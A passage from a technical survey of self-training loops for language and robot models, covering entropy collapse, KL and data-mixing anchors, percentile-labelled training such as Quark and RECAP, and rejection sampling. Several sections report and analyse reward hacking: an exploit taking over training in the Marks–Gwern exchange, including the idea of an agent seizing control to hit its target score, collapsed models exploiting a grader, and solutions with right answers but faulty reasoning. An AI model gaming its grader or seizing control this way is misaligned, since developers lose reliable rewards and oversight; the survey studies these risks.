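Developers can interfere with this narrowing. Cui and colleagues restrained updates on the small share of tokens that contributed most to it. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in a training library's documentation, one version kept entropy more than ten times higher than in the ordinary run when that run's entropy levelled off. The baseline was GRPO, which grades each answer against other answers to the same prompt. The average score over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model.

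In the longer runs reported in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026), ordinary GRPO also levelled off, after about 100,000 training samples, while runs with controlled entropy kept improving. But one of the methods from Cui and colleagues lost performance after 300,000 samples because entropy grew out of control. Holding entropy at a fixed target was also unstable, and a slowly declining target worked better.

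Petrenko and colleagues found that a model's entropy over the whole training run predicted its accuracy better than its entropy at the end. Models that kept more entropy were also easier to train on new tasks. Rounding probabilities to 16-bit numbers made the usual collapse in entropy worse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that suitable limits on how far one update can change a token's probability are enough to prevent the collapse without a KL penalty or entropy bonus.

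The idea of a fixed trade-off between entropy and performance hasn't held up well. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used an adjustable bonus to hold a 7-billion-parameter model's entropy near its level before training. Accuracy on a competition mathematics test kept rising and passed that of the run whose entropy collapsed, so the gains can't all have come from losing entropy. The correlation between entropy and average accuracy during training also ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following one.

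Low entropy doesn't always mean poor results either. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71 per cent of a standard set of mathematics problems. The best method on that set solved 77 per cent.

Part of the explanation may be that entropy measures variety in wording, while the lemma is about variety in reward. A model can phrase the same wrong answer in a thousand ways and give training nothing to select. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a run that came close to this. Its accuracy fell from 60.8 per cent to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps, as the model wrote until it hit the length limit and stopped giving answers in the required form. Nearly every attempt then failed, so there were few differences in reward to learn from, and the model never recovered. (Ties of this kind, among answers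 to one prompt, matter a great deal in group-relative training.)

Variety in wording can still help a model find rare good answers. *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026) compared models prepared for reinforcement learning in different ways. On geometry problems, the high-entropy model was behind when given one attempt, but when one correct answer in 16 attempts was enough, it scored 5.2 points higher than one of the low-entropy models.

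Loss of spread slows many standard training runs, but it is an unreliable safety limit. The model stops improving wherever variety happens to run out, which may be well short of useful performance, and developers have good commercial reasons to remove the limit.

### Anchors that stay fixed

A KL penalty to a frozen reference model stops the policy at a distance the developer can influence. The policy that maximizes the average of R minus β · KL must do at least as well on that objective as the reference model, whose KL is zero. This gives

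KL(π, π₀) ≤ (gain in average reward) / β

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the KL penalty has weight β = 0.1, the optimal policy diverges from the original model by at most 10 nats, however long training lasts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when β = 0, the objective does not depend on the original model.

The penalty can also stop a moving percentile mark. The truncation weights from the previous section always average 1 under the current policy, so the KL divergence is at most 1/β nats when the effects of the weights and the penalty balance. With q = 0.1 and β = 1, the mark stops at a level reached by about one in 200,000 of the reference model's outputs and one in ten of the trained policy's. The other nine tenths of the trained policy's outputs still count as failures, but the penalty now cancels their effect on training.

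Another anchor is original data, which the developer mixes into every round. Ferbach and colleagues use λ for the ratio of picked samples to original ones. If the loop starts from the distribution of the original data and λ is below 1/(K − 1), then after any number of rounds

KL(πₜ, π₀) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

The bound follows from the limit on H. Suppose no output is currently more than M times as probable as it was originally. Picking can raise that factor to at most KM, and mixing then averages it with the original data's factor of 1:

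new factor ≤ (1 + λKM) / (1 + λ)

This has a fixed point at M = 1 / (1 − λ(K − 1)), and a loop that starts below it never exceeds it. With K = 4 and λ = 0.25, picks make up a fifth of the training data. No output becomes more than four times as probable as it was originally, and the KL divergence stays below 1.39 nats.

The argument also works for the top-tenth rule, with 10 in place of K. If winners make up one nineteenth of each round's training data, no output's probability can ever more than double from its starting value. The disastrous output that began at one in a million, and could become certain after six unanchored rounds, never exceeds two in a million. Improvement is slow and limited, because eighteen nineteenths of the training data never gets better, but Ferbach and colleagues prove that reward under mixing stays above its starting level whenever the original samples differ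 in reward.

In the image experiment with mixing, two thirds of the training data was real. The classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward rose before levelling off. At that ratio, the formula guarantees stability only for choices between two candidates. The experiment kept one generated image in twenty, so the loop can be stable well outside the conditions the formula covers.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the theory to choosers who disagree and make random errors. Without original data the loop still converges, but a tiny change in rewards can change where it converges. If one output scores 1.00 and another 1.01, the second eventually takes over completely, but lowering its score by 0.02 would make the first take over instead. When original data make up more than 1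 − 1/K of each round, the same threshold as in the KL bound, the loop has a single resting point that small changes in reward barely move.

Restarting each round from the original checkpoint does not reliably limit how far the model moves if the developer trains it on winners sampled from the latest policy. The weights are reset, but the data still reflect the selection from earlier rounds. A perfect fit to those data gives the same distribution wherever training began, so the restart limits movement only because a short training run fits the data imperfectly. Restarting does reliably limit total movement if the samples also come from the original model, because each round then repeats the first and its divergence stays at ln(1/q) nats.

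### Anchors that move

A tight KL penalty can also stop useful learning. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for far longer than usual. The penalty term came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank, so they periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. Validation scores had been getting worse, but they began to improve after the first replacement.

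Each time the reference model is replaced, the policy can again move as far as the penalty allows. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimum after i such stages is the same as the optimum under a single penalty of strength β/i to the original model. Each stage multiplies the previous policy by e^(R/β), so i stages multiply the original by e^(iR/β), up to normalization. Ferbach and colleagues' 1/t result holds for the same reason.

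For example, if rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 1, each stage shifts the whole distribution up by 1 without narrowing it. The divergence from the current reference is 0.5 nats at the end of every stage, but the divergence from the original model grows from 0.5 nats after one stage to 2 after two, 4.5 after three and 50 after ten. A developer who monitors only the divergence from the current reference would miss this growth.

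Despite this, moving the reference sometimes gives better results by an independent standard. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize forum posts, and a separate gold reward model compared the results with reference summaries. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 62.2 per cent with a fixed reference and 78.1 per cent when the reference was reset. Resets made almost no difference for the strongest of the four models. Weakening the fixed penalty didn't match the resets, although under the formula the optima should coincide. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to the path training takes, which leads to regions where small changes to the model barely affect its reward and where the proxy is more accurate. That may well be right, but this explanation puts no limit on total movement. On a different task, the largest model did worse with resets, with a win rate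 of 49.2 per cent compared with 52.8 per cent under the fixed penalty.

### Choosers who drift or mislead

Unlike the results so far, which assume the chooser's taste is fixed, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies people who gradually come to like what the model shows them. The loop then has no single best level to converge to. If the model trains only on the outputs people pick, an output that starts with a large enough lead in both probability and people's taste becomes the only one the model produces. If a large enough share of the training data is original data, the loop again settles at the same point whatever the starting conditions.

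Some of the people making the selections may want the model to get worse. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider a platform whose rival pays people to make misleading choices. The outcome depends on the covariance between e^R for the genuine users and e^R for the hostile ones. If it is positive, the genuine users' average reward still rises to its maximum. If it is negative, that reward may oscillate or fall. Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence.

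This is compatible with the earlier bound. The proof that original data limit movement requires only that picking multiplies a probability by at most K, which is true even when the chooser is hostile. Original data can therefore limit how far the policy moves but can't ensure that it moves in a good direction.

Good choosers may also fail to help if models train on each other's outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, prove that two models trained this way converge if enough of each one's data is real. In a simulation with simple Gaussian models, they increased the share of human-picked data for one model. Both models scored better by their own users' standards when they influenced each other weakly, but when the influence was strong, the model with more human-picked data still improved while the other got worse.

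## Percentile labels given to the model as an instruction

The loops described so far discard failing outputs. Developers can instead keep every output and train the model to produce each one when given its grade as input. When they use the model, they ask for the top grade. The grade then works as an instruction, and its meaning depends on which outputs the developers compared.

Bayes' rule gives the result for a model that fits its training data exactly. With the top label in its input, the model produces output y with probability

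π(y | x, top) = π(y | x) · P(top | x, y) / P(top | x)

where π(y | x) is the distribution that supplied the training data. If the label marks the top fraction q of outputs to a prompt, this multiplies the probability of each passing output by 1/q and gives the rest zero, just as filtering and retraining would. But this model has also learned what poor outputs look like, and it can still produce them if someone asks.

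The decision transformer, from 2021, is an early design of this kind. It trains on recorded episodes of a task, such as an Atari game, each written as a sequence of scores, observations and actions. It learns to predict the next action from the episode so far and the score still to come. To get good play, a developer enters a high score, and the model imitates the episodes that earned it. An online decision transformer also adds its own episodes to the training data.

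### Three targets

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks wanted agents that could improve on human demonstrations while still behaving in broadly human ways. The post considers three ways to choose the reward requested from the model: a fixed value (like a satisficer), a percentile of past rewards (a quantilizer), or a random draw with an exponential bias toward high rewards (closer to an optimizer). Marks was most excited about the percentile and more nervous about the exponential bias. In the exponential version, the developer draws a target r with probability proportional to e^r times r's frequency in the record, then requests r.

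An example from the comments under the post shows the differences. Suppose the record holds 10,000 episodes. The scores of all but one follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. In the remaining episode, the agent found an exploit by chance, a way of scoring that the developer didn't intend, and got 10,000.

| Request | Matching episodes | Chance that the next episode uses the exploit |
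|---|---|---|
| A score near 100 | Ordinary episodes only | 0 |
| A score in the top 5 per cent | 499 ordinary episodes and the exploit | 1 in 500 |
| Any score, weighted by e^score | The exploit outweighs all the rest | Almost 1 |

These figures assume an exact fit and that the percentile target means "anything in the top 5 per cent", as Marks reads it in the comments. The post itself describes requesting the specific reward at that percentile, here about 125, which would exclude the exploit.

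The comparison with a satisficer is loose. A satisficer that wants 100 would accept 130, whereas a model asked for 100 imitates episodes that scored 100 and isn't trained to exceed that score. The fixed request does stop the climb, but it also gives up the improvement Marks wanted.

To limit drift under a moving target, Marks suggests always drawing a fixed share of the training data, perhaps half, from the original human episodes. With a top-5-per-cent target, half is too little to stop the drift. If the other half comes from the latest policy, each round still makes the best outputs about 10 times as common, compared with 20 times without the human episodes. By the fixed-point argument for mixing in original data, human episodes would have to make up more than 95 per cent of the training data to keep this growth bounded.

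### Quark's growing pool

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, built a percentile-labelled training loop for language models. Their main experiment reduced the toxicity of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, in four steps:

1. Sample. The model continues each of 85,000 prompts from a collection designed to provoke offensive text. An automatic service scores every continuation from 0 (toxic) to 1 (not toxic).
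2. Sort. The program ranks all the continuations collected so far and splits them into five equal groups. Each group has its own reward token, a marker that goes into the model's input.
3. Train. The model learns to produce the text in each group when it sees that group's token. A KL penalty discourages it from straying from the original GPT-2.
4. Explore. The model writes new continuations with the top token in its input. These join the pool, and the program sorts everything again.

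Lu and colleagues gave the model the top token, generated 25 continuations of each test prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score. That score averaged 0.527 for GPT-2, 0.218 for a version trained with PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and 0.196 for Quark. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 52 per cent for GPT-2, 4.4 per cent for PPO and 3.5 per cent for Quark. Human raters saw less difference between the two trained models. On prompts from the same collection, they judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12 per cent of comparisons and more toxic in another 12 per cent.

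Lu and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. The table gives the results on validation prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger language model predicts the text, so a lower figure suggests more fluent writing. The last column measures diversity as the number of distinct word pairs relative to the text's length.

| Version | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity |
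|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Quark | 0.194 | 12.7 | 0.79 |
| Explores with a random token | 0.286 | 12.4 | 0.80 |
| Explores with the original GPT-2 | 0.291 | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| Trains on the top group only | 0.115 | 21.9 | 0.43 |
| Trains on the top group only, with no tokens | 0.263 | 14.2 | 0.73 |
| Has no KL penalty | 0.192 | 13.3 | 0.79 |

The version that explores with the original GPT-2 in effect has a frozen comparison set, because its pool contains only GPT-2's own writing. Its toxicity on the test prompts was 0.291, compared with 0.527 for GPT-2, so much of the benefit seems to come from the labels alone. Letting the improved model refill the pool lowered toxicity further, to 0.194.

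Training on the top group alone lowered toxicity most but made fluency and diversity much worse. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a small set of texts. Keeping the worse groups in training apparently preserved much of the model's general ability to write. Toxicity more than doubled in the version without tokens, which is harder to explain. A token attached to every training example carries no information, so removing it should have made little difference.

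Splitting the pool into more groups, which makes the top group more selective, also lowered toxicity and made the language slightly worse. The KL penalty had little effect at the standard setting. It also runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, averaging over text from the original GPT-2 instead of the trained model. It therefore mostly penalizes the trained model for assigning low probability to text GPT-2 would be likely to write, and the earlier limit on total divergence doesn't apply.

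Lu and colleagues also plotted toxicity during training for each of the five groups, and it fell steadily in all of them. Each group's token therefore came to stand for less toxic text, so someone who asked for the worst group late in training would get cleaner text than someone who asked for it at the start.

The size of this drift depends on whether old outputs stay in the pool. Take one prompt and a model that fits its data exactly, and add an equal batch each round. If the pool keeps everything, the top-fifth mark rises much more slowly than it would if each batch replaced the last:

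| Round | Rarity of the mark under the original model, latest batch only | Rarity of the mark, whole pool kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| 2 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 15 |
| 3 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 35 |
| 4 | 1 in 625 | 1 in 70 |
| 6 | 1 in 15,625 | 1 in 210 |

Keeping old outputs in the pool slows the rise in the standard but doesn't stop it. It also means that the bottom label covers some surprisingly good outputs. Once the pool includes four new batches, an output that beats 80 per cent of the original model's outputs still falls in the worst fifth.

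### Labels on a fixed corpus

The same kind of label behaves differently when the training data stay fixed. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) added labels during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic scorer graded each sentence or line of code, and a marker in front of it labeled it good or bad. After training, they had the models generate text following the good marker.

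For toxicity, the mark was so strict that only about 5 per cent of sentences counted as good. For personal information and Python coding style, good meant that the scorer found no violations, which is the highest possible reward. In every task the mark was a fixed number applied to a fixed corpus, so nothing the model wrote could raise it.

The average toxicity score of the model's text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. It kept falling throughout training with no clear sign of levelling off, much as Quark's did. But the good label meant the same thing throughout, and the model was getting better at following it. A falling toxicity curve is therefore not enough to show that the pass mark is moving. A developer also has to check what the label means at different times, as Lu and colleagues did with their separate groups.

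Korbak and colleagues also tried discarding low-scoring documents. Across the three tasks, labelling balanced cleaner text and general ability more reliably than discarding did, though discarding gave better scores on coding style. As in Quark, it seems useful to let a model learn from poor text as long as that text is labelled as poor.

### RECAP: percentile labels for robots

Researchers have also used percentile labels to train robots. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It trains a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso.

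RECAP grades individual movements, although people judge only whether a whole attempt succeeded. A second network, the value function V, bridges the gap by estimating how many steps remain before success. Each step costs 1 point, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. During fine-tuning, the advantage of the movement at time t is

A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(situation 50 steps later) − V(situation now)

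The advantage, A, is positive when the robot got closer to finishing than the value function expected. If A exceeds a threshold for the task, the training input includes the words "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The developers leave the label out 30 per cent of the time so that the model also learns to act without one. In use, the robot always gets the positive label.

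This standard can change because the threshold depends on the latest attempts, and the value function's predictions change as the developers retrain it on everything collected so far. A movement that did better than predicted in the first iteration may only match the prediction in the second.

The main text of *π∗0.6* sets the pretraining threshold at the "30% percentile" of the value function's predictions, which could mean that 70 per cent of movements pass. The appendix settles the matter by giving the share that passes in each phase:

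| Phase | Share labelled positive |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on human demonstrations | About 30 per cent |
| First fine-tuning on demonstrations of the task | All |
| Fine-tuning on the robot's own attempts | About 40 per cent in each iteration |
| The same, for T-shirts and shorts | About 10 per cent |
| Human corrections during attempts | All |

Amin and colleagues always label human corrections positive, whatever the value function estimates, because they assume that an expert who takes over from the robot does the right thing. This rule is absolute, although the labeling scheme is otherwise relative. They also restart each iteration from the pretrained checkpoint, which they found helps avoid drift. Earlier improvements still carry over through the accumulated data.

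RECAP more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for espresso and for a varied laundry task, compared with fine-tuning on demonstrations alone, and roughly halved the failure rate. For T-shirts and shorts, the success rate passed 90 per cent after one iteration. The second iteration mainly made the robot faster, and throughput rose by 50 per cent over the two iterations. Once nearly every attempt was succeeding, a label that recorded only success would have added little to training, but the top-10-per-cent label could still separate fast folding from slow folding, so training could continue to improve speed.

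In box assembly, throughput fell after the first iteration, then rose to twice its starting level after the second. Two iterations are too few to show whether the rising pass mark eventually causes problems.

Developers can ask for more than the positive label by using guidance, which compares the model's predictions with and without the label and exaggerates the difference. A movement a gets probability proportional to

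π(a) · (π(a | positive) / π(a))ʷ

where w = 1 is the ordinary request. If the label depended only on the situation and the movement, raising w would change nothing, because the ratio would be the same for every positive movement. Real labels are noisy, and the same movement may pass on one attempt and fail on another. A larger w then favours movements that pass most reliably, and as w grows without limit the model approaches a maximizer of the chance of earning the label. Amin and colleagues found that high settings could make the robot's motions overly aggressive. They relied mainly on the threshold and used a moderate w, such as 1.5 to 2.5, where it helped.

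### Tests by other groups

Other robotics groups have since adopted the method, generally with the 30 per cent share that Amin and colleagues used in pretraining rather than the 40 per cent they used in fine-tuning. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) sets the cutoff at the 70th percentile of advantages across its whole combined dataset. Movements below it get no label instead of a negative one.

O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026), in *DistAL*, trained a RECAP-style model as a baseline for their own method. In simulation, it raised average success from 75.1 to 77.2 per cent, while fine-tuning on successful attempts alone gave 74.8 per cent. On two tasks with real robot arms, it raised average success from 44 to 60 per cent. When the camera view changed, the labels raised success from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent. But they lowered it from 77.8 to 64.0 per cent when the layout changed, and from 76.6 to 65.2 per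 cent when the instruction was reworded. O'Mahoney and Havoutis suspect that in these last two cases the scene still looked familiar although the right behavior had changed.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested one round of RECAP on five tasks, also with mixed results. Mean success rose from 81.0 to 85.8 per cent, with most of the gain coming from a phone-charging task. Success fell slightly in flower arranging and phone packaging, though with 120 trials per task both drops could be due to chance.

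The percentile may not have been the main influence on those labels. Human-controlled frames were always labelled positive and, if attempts were of similar length, made up roughly 30 to 60 per cent of the training data, depending on the task. A positive label therefore often meant that a person had been in control.

The method proposed in *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses an absolute standard. It trains only on successful attempts and gives extra weight to the parts that resemble the moments before a failure. It averaged 97.3 per cent, but it also trained continuously on new attempts from up to 96 robots, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

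*RePO-VLA* (2026) used an open-source reproduction of RECAP because the official code was not available at submission. It compares only the learning step, on a fixed amount of data, and explicitly does not claim that either method is better. O'Mahoney and Havoutis likewise leave repeated rounds to future work. These comparisons suggest that training on percentile labels can improve a robot once, but they don't test what happens as the mark rises over many rounds.

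### Whether one exploit takes over at once

Marks argues that an agent trained this way would adopt new behaviors slowly, which would give people time to notice bad ones. In the comments on Marks's post, the writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that a capable model learns how its environment works, so a single success might be enough to change its strategy. Similarly, a rat that finds food in a new arm of a maze may go straight there next time.

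Marks replied with an example in which one of 10,000 episodes uses an exploit and the agent aims for the top 5 per cent, or 500 episodes. A model that always used the exploit would predict the other 499 episodes in that group very badly, so training should make the exploit only slightly more likely.

Gwern answered that the model doesn't store the exact distribution of past scores. After a score of 10,000 where scores had been around 100, it should revise its estimate of the distribution, since the 95th percentile may be far higher, and it would then switch strategies at once. Gwern also argued that an exploit giving the agent enough control could let it hit any target reliably, by seizing control first and then shedding points until it reached the target score. An agent that had fallen behind its target might also risk the exploit to catch up.

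Marks answered that an online decision transformer does keep a record of past episodes and trains on repeated samples from it. The developer's program calculates the target from that record, so the model never has to guess it. The model also learns to imitate past episodes that earned a given reward, rather than to make that reward as likely as possible.

Marks is right about how the designs described here set their targets. Quark sorts its pool and attaches the tokens by rank, so one extreme score takes first place and barely moves the cutoff. Gwern's objection would be stronger if the developer requested a score higher than any in the record. Marks notes that decision transformers sometimes outperform their training data when asked for such a score, and after one exploit, the nearest example to imitate would be that exploit.

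Bayes' rule also limits the damage from an exploit that reliably hits the target. If an action guaranteed a score in the top 5 per cent, a model that fitted its record exactly and was asked for such a score would take that action at most 20 times as often as it appeared in the record. An action with a frequency of one in 10,000 would rise to at most one in 500, the same figure as in Marks's example. This is the same bound as the quantilizer's, and it loosens with every round.

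The bound assumes that the model fits the recorded actions exactly. If a model plans toward the target, training corrects it whenever its plans differ from those actions, but not in situations the record doesn't cover. Gwern also points out that a large model could learn about an exploit from text without ever trying it. The arithmetic can't rule out a sudden switch in such cases.

Even with an exact fit, the exploit soon becomes common. Suppose the agent retrains after every episode and is always asked for the top 5 per cent. With n exploits in the record, the next episode is an exploit with probability n/500, so the number of exploits grows on average by a factor of about 2.7 every 500 episodes. After about 3,100 new episodes, exploits fill the top 5 per cent, and every later episode is an exploit. If the agent retrains only after replacing all 10,000 episodes, the expected number of exploits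 goes from 1 to 20, then 400, 8,000 and 10,000.

So Marks has the better argument about the first update, but Gwern is still right to warn against relying on a slow transition. How much time people have depends mainly on how fast episodes accumulate. A simulated game could produce 3,100 episodes in an afternoon, while RECAP's laundry robots, at 300 attempts per iteration, would need more than ten iterations.

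Marks proposes experiments that could settle the remaining disagreement. One would train an agent on an Atari game with a known bug that gives unlimited points, then measure how long the agent takes to find the bug and how abruptly it starts to rely on it. The exchange includes no experimental results.

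## Rejection sampling: training on the best of a model's own outputs

Rejection sampling is the usual name for the sample-and-filter loop described earlier. The developer draws n outputs per prompt, discards the weak ones instead of labelling them, fine-tunes the model on the rest, and repeats. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" of training on preferences.

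Repeated rounds of rejection sampling eventually stop improving quality. The outputs may all meet the standard, have become too similar to select among, or score well because of the grader's mistakes. The most likely cause depends partly on the rule for keeping outputs.

### Three rules for keeping outputs

Under the best-of-n rule, the developer keeps the highest-scoring output for each prompt. This standard is relative, and the set of outputs being compared changes with each batch. In the ten-answer example, the developer keeps the answer that scored 84 from the first batch and the one that scored 99 from the second.

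A correct-or-incorrect rule keeps the outputs that pass a check, such as matching the known answer to a math problem. The standard is absolute, so a prompt may contribute anywhere from none to all of its outputs.

A scheduled mark, the hybrid described earlier, is a number that the developer raises between rounds of fine-tuning.

The first two rules differ less when outputs tie. If the grader gives only 0 or 1, any correct output counts as the best of n, and once the model always answers correctly, best-of-n selection has no further effect.

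### The best-of-n distribution

Let F(y) be the percentile of y under the original policy π₀, written as a number from 0 to 1. For y to be the best of n, one of the n draws must be y and the other n − 1 must all score lower. If no two outputs tie and each one is rare enough that it practically never comes up twice, this gives

πₙ(y) = n · π₀(y) · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹

With n = 4, the very best outputs become four times as probable and the median output half as probable. Top-q selection would remove the median output entirely, but here it is sometimes the best of the four samples.

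The KL divergence is the average over the winners of

ln( πₙ(y) / π₀(y) ) = ln n + (n − 1) · ln F(y)

The best of n draws has F(y) ≤ u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. For a variable with that distribution, the average of ln F(y) is −1/n, which gives the formula that Gao and colleagues use:

KL(πₙ, π₀) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula can be badly wrong when its assumptions fail. In its example, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The same limit applies to a correct-or-incorrect grader if half of the original model's outputs are correct, because even perfect selection can only double their probability.

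Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that the best-of-n policy also maximizes the average of ln F(y), the logarithm of the output's percentile, under a KL penalty of strength β = 1/(n − 1). Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises this logarithm as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th, so the objective mostly discourages bad outputs. They conjecture that this makes the grader harder to exploit.

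### Why rounds multiply

The best of n draws scores at or below a given level with probability Fⁿ, where F is the probability for a single draw. If a new policy reproduces the winners exactly, a second round of best-of-n raises Fⁿ to the power n again, and after k rounds the probability is F to the power nᵏ. So k exact rounds of best-of-n give the same policy as one round of best-of-nᵏ. For n = 4:

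| Rounds | Equivalent single selection | KL from the original policy, in nats | Average percentile under the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of 4 | 0.64 | 80.0 |
| 2 | Best of 16 | 1.84 | 94.1 |
| 3 | Best of 64 | 3.17 | 98.5 |
| 4 | Best of 256 | 4.55 | 99.6 |
| 5 | Best of 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9 |

Five rounds take 20 samples per prompt instead of 1,024. Each round moves the policy only 0.64 nats, but its distance from the original policy grows much faster than the sum of those steps. The strength of the implied KL penalty falls from 1/3 after one round to 1/1,023 after five.

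*Faster WIND* (2024) shows that outputs tied for the best score keep their original proportions, as they do in Ferbach and colleagues' loop.

### Best-of-n in practice

Real training can fall far short of these figures. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on the best of 8, 16 or 32 outputs per prompt, and repeated this until the reward had stayed at about the same level for three rounds. That took 15 to 18 rounds with 8 outputs and 10 to 12 with 16 or 32.

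Fifteen exact rounds of best-of-8 would be equivalent to picking the best of about 35 trillion outputs. In one run with 8 outputs, the average reward rose from 0.77 to 2.18, while picking the best of 8 outputs from the starting model gave 2.91. Even allowing for differences between training and test conditions, the whole run seems to have raised the reward less than one exact round would have.

The set-up explains much of the gap. Each round used 2,048 prompts from a pool of about 82,000, so more than half of the prompts never went through selection, and any improvement on them had to carry over from others. Two passes over a few thousand winning outputs also don't teach a network to reproduce the distribution of those outputs.

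The reward probably levelled off mainly because the model fitted the selected outputs imperfectly, though the cause is hard to establish. The outputs hadn't met the standard, because a best-of-8 rule still prefers one output whenever the scores differ. There was no obvious loss of variety, since the ratio of distinct word pairs fell only from 0.250 to 0.237, although a measure taken across many prompts could miss eight near-identical answers to the same one. Stricter selection by the grader also still seemed to help. When people compared the two models on 100 prompts, they preferred the 32-output model 40 times and the 8-output model 24 times.

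*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method, repeatedly training a model on its highest-scoring outputs, and the model did collapse when there was no KL penalty. It reached the highest reward but gave very similar answers to different prompts. Across the paper's experiments, collapsed models often apologized and refused, invented messages about belonging to a technology company's support team, or added irrelevant platitudes. The model lost variety and exploited the grader at the same time, because it had found a kind of reply that scored well on almost every prompt. With the penalty, the reward levelled off slightly lower and the answers stayed nearly as varied as the original model's.

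Meta used best-of-n selection for its Llama chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions. Rejection sampling was the only reinforcement method until the fourth, after which Meta also ran PPO on each rejection-sampled model before sampling again. Meta trained the third version only on the second version's outputs, but later versions also used the best outputs from all earlier rounds. Including these older outputs slows the rise of the standard, as it did in Quark's pool.

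Only the largest Llama 2 model generated samples, and the smaller models trained on the best of them, so the smaller models' own progress didn't raise their pass mark. Llama 2's training recipe also changed between versions, so comparing the versions can't show where best-of-n selection alone would have levelled off. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports drawing 10 to 30 outputs per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

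### Marks raised on a schedule

Gulcehre and colleagues separate sampling from selection. In a Grow step, the current policy writes a large set of translations. Several Improve steps then apply the rising marks to that set. Raising the mark on a fixed set can only concentrate training on the best translations already in it, so getting better ones requires another Grow step.

On German-to-English translation, the average reward on a 100-point scale developed as follows:

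| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |

Human raters disagreed with this ranking. They scored every version of the method above the model trained only on human translations, but they rated the version with a single Grow step highest, even though further Grow steps kept raising the reward. Of the early results, this is the clearest case of exploiting the grader, and it occurred even though people had chosen the pass marks. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model became less accurate as the policy's outputs became less like the reward model's training data, and they suggest collecting new human ratings and updating the reward model between Grow steps.

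Outputs can also reach the top of the reward scale, and then no fixed mark on that scale can require a higher score. Picking the best of 200 translations from a model that had been through three Improve steps brought the reward to its maximum, above that of the human reference translations.

### Correct-or-incorrect filtering

With a correct-or-incorrect grader, one exact round would be enough. If the model solves a problem with probability p, keeping only correct answers moves it ln(1/p) nats, and every later output passes. Further rounds help only because sampling and fitting are imperfect. For example, 32 attempts at a problem the model solves 1 per cent of the time have a 28 per cent chance of including a correct answer. If training on other problems raises the success rate to 5 per cent, that chance becomes 81 per cent, so in the next round the model can learn from problems that contributed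 nothing before.

*Beyond Human Data* tested this method, which it calls ReST-EM, on Google's PaLM 2 models. The researchers drew 32 solutions for each of 7,500 mathematics problems and 64 for each of 2,342 programming problems. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data. In each round, they went back to the original model and fine-tuned it on samples from the latest model.

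In mathematics, most of the gain came in the first round. The largest model scored 41 per cent on the test problems after the second round and 41.9 per cent after the third. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3 per cent, so resampling from a better model helped a little. In programming, the second round made test results worse.

The models were still far from meeting the standard on the test problems. Lost variety doesn't explain the slowdown well either, because the fine-tuned mathematics model was more likely than the original to solve a problem at least once in K attempts, for every K the researchers tried. The best clue is that scores on the training problems kept rising steadily while test scores didn't. The researchers suspect overfitting, in which a model can meet a fixed standard on its training prompts without meeting it elsewhere. Overfitting would also explain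 why results were worse with the smaller programming set.

Even this kind of grader can be exploited if it checks only the final answer. In preliminary experiments, the researchers showed the model the correct answers to hard problems and asked it for solutions. The model then produced many more solutions with the right answer but faulty reasoning, which the filter would have accepted.

### BOND and the moving anchor

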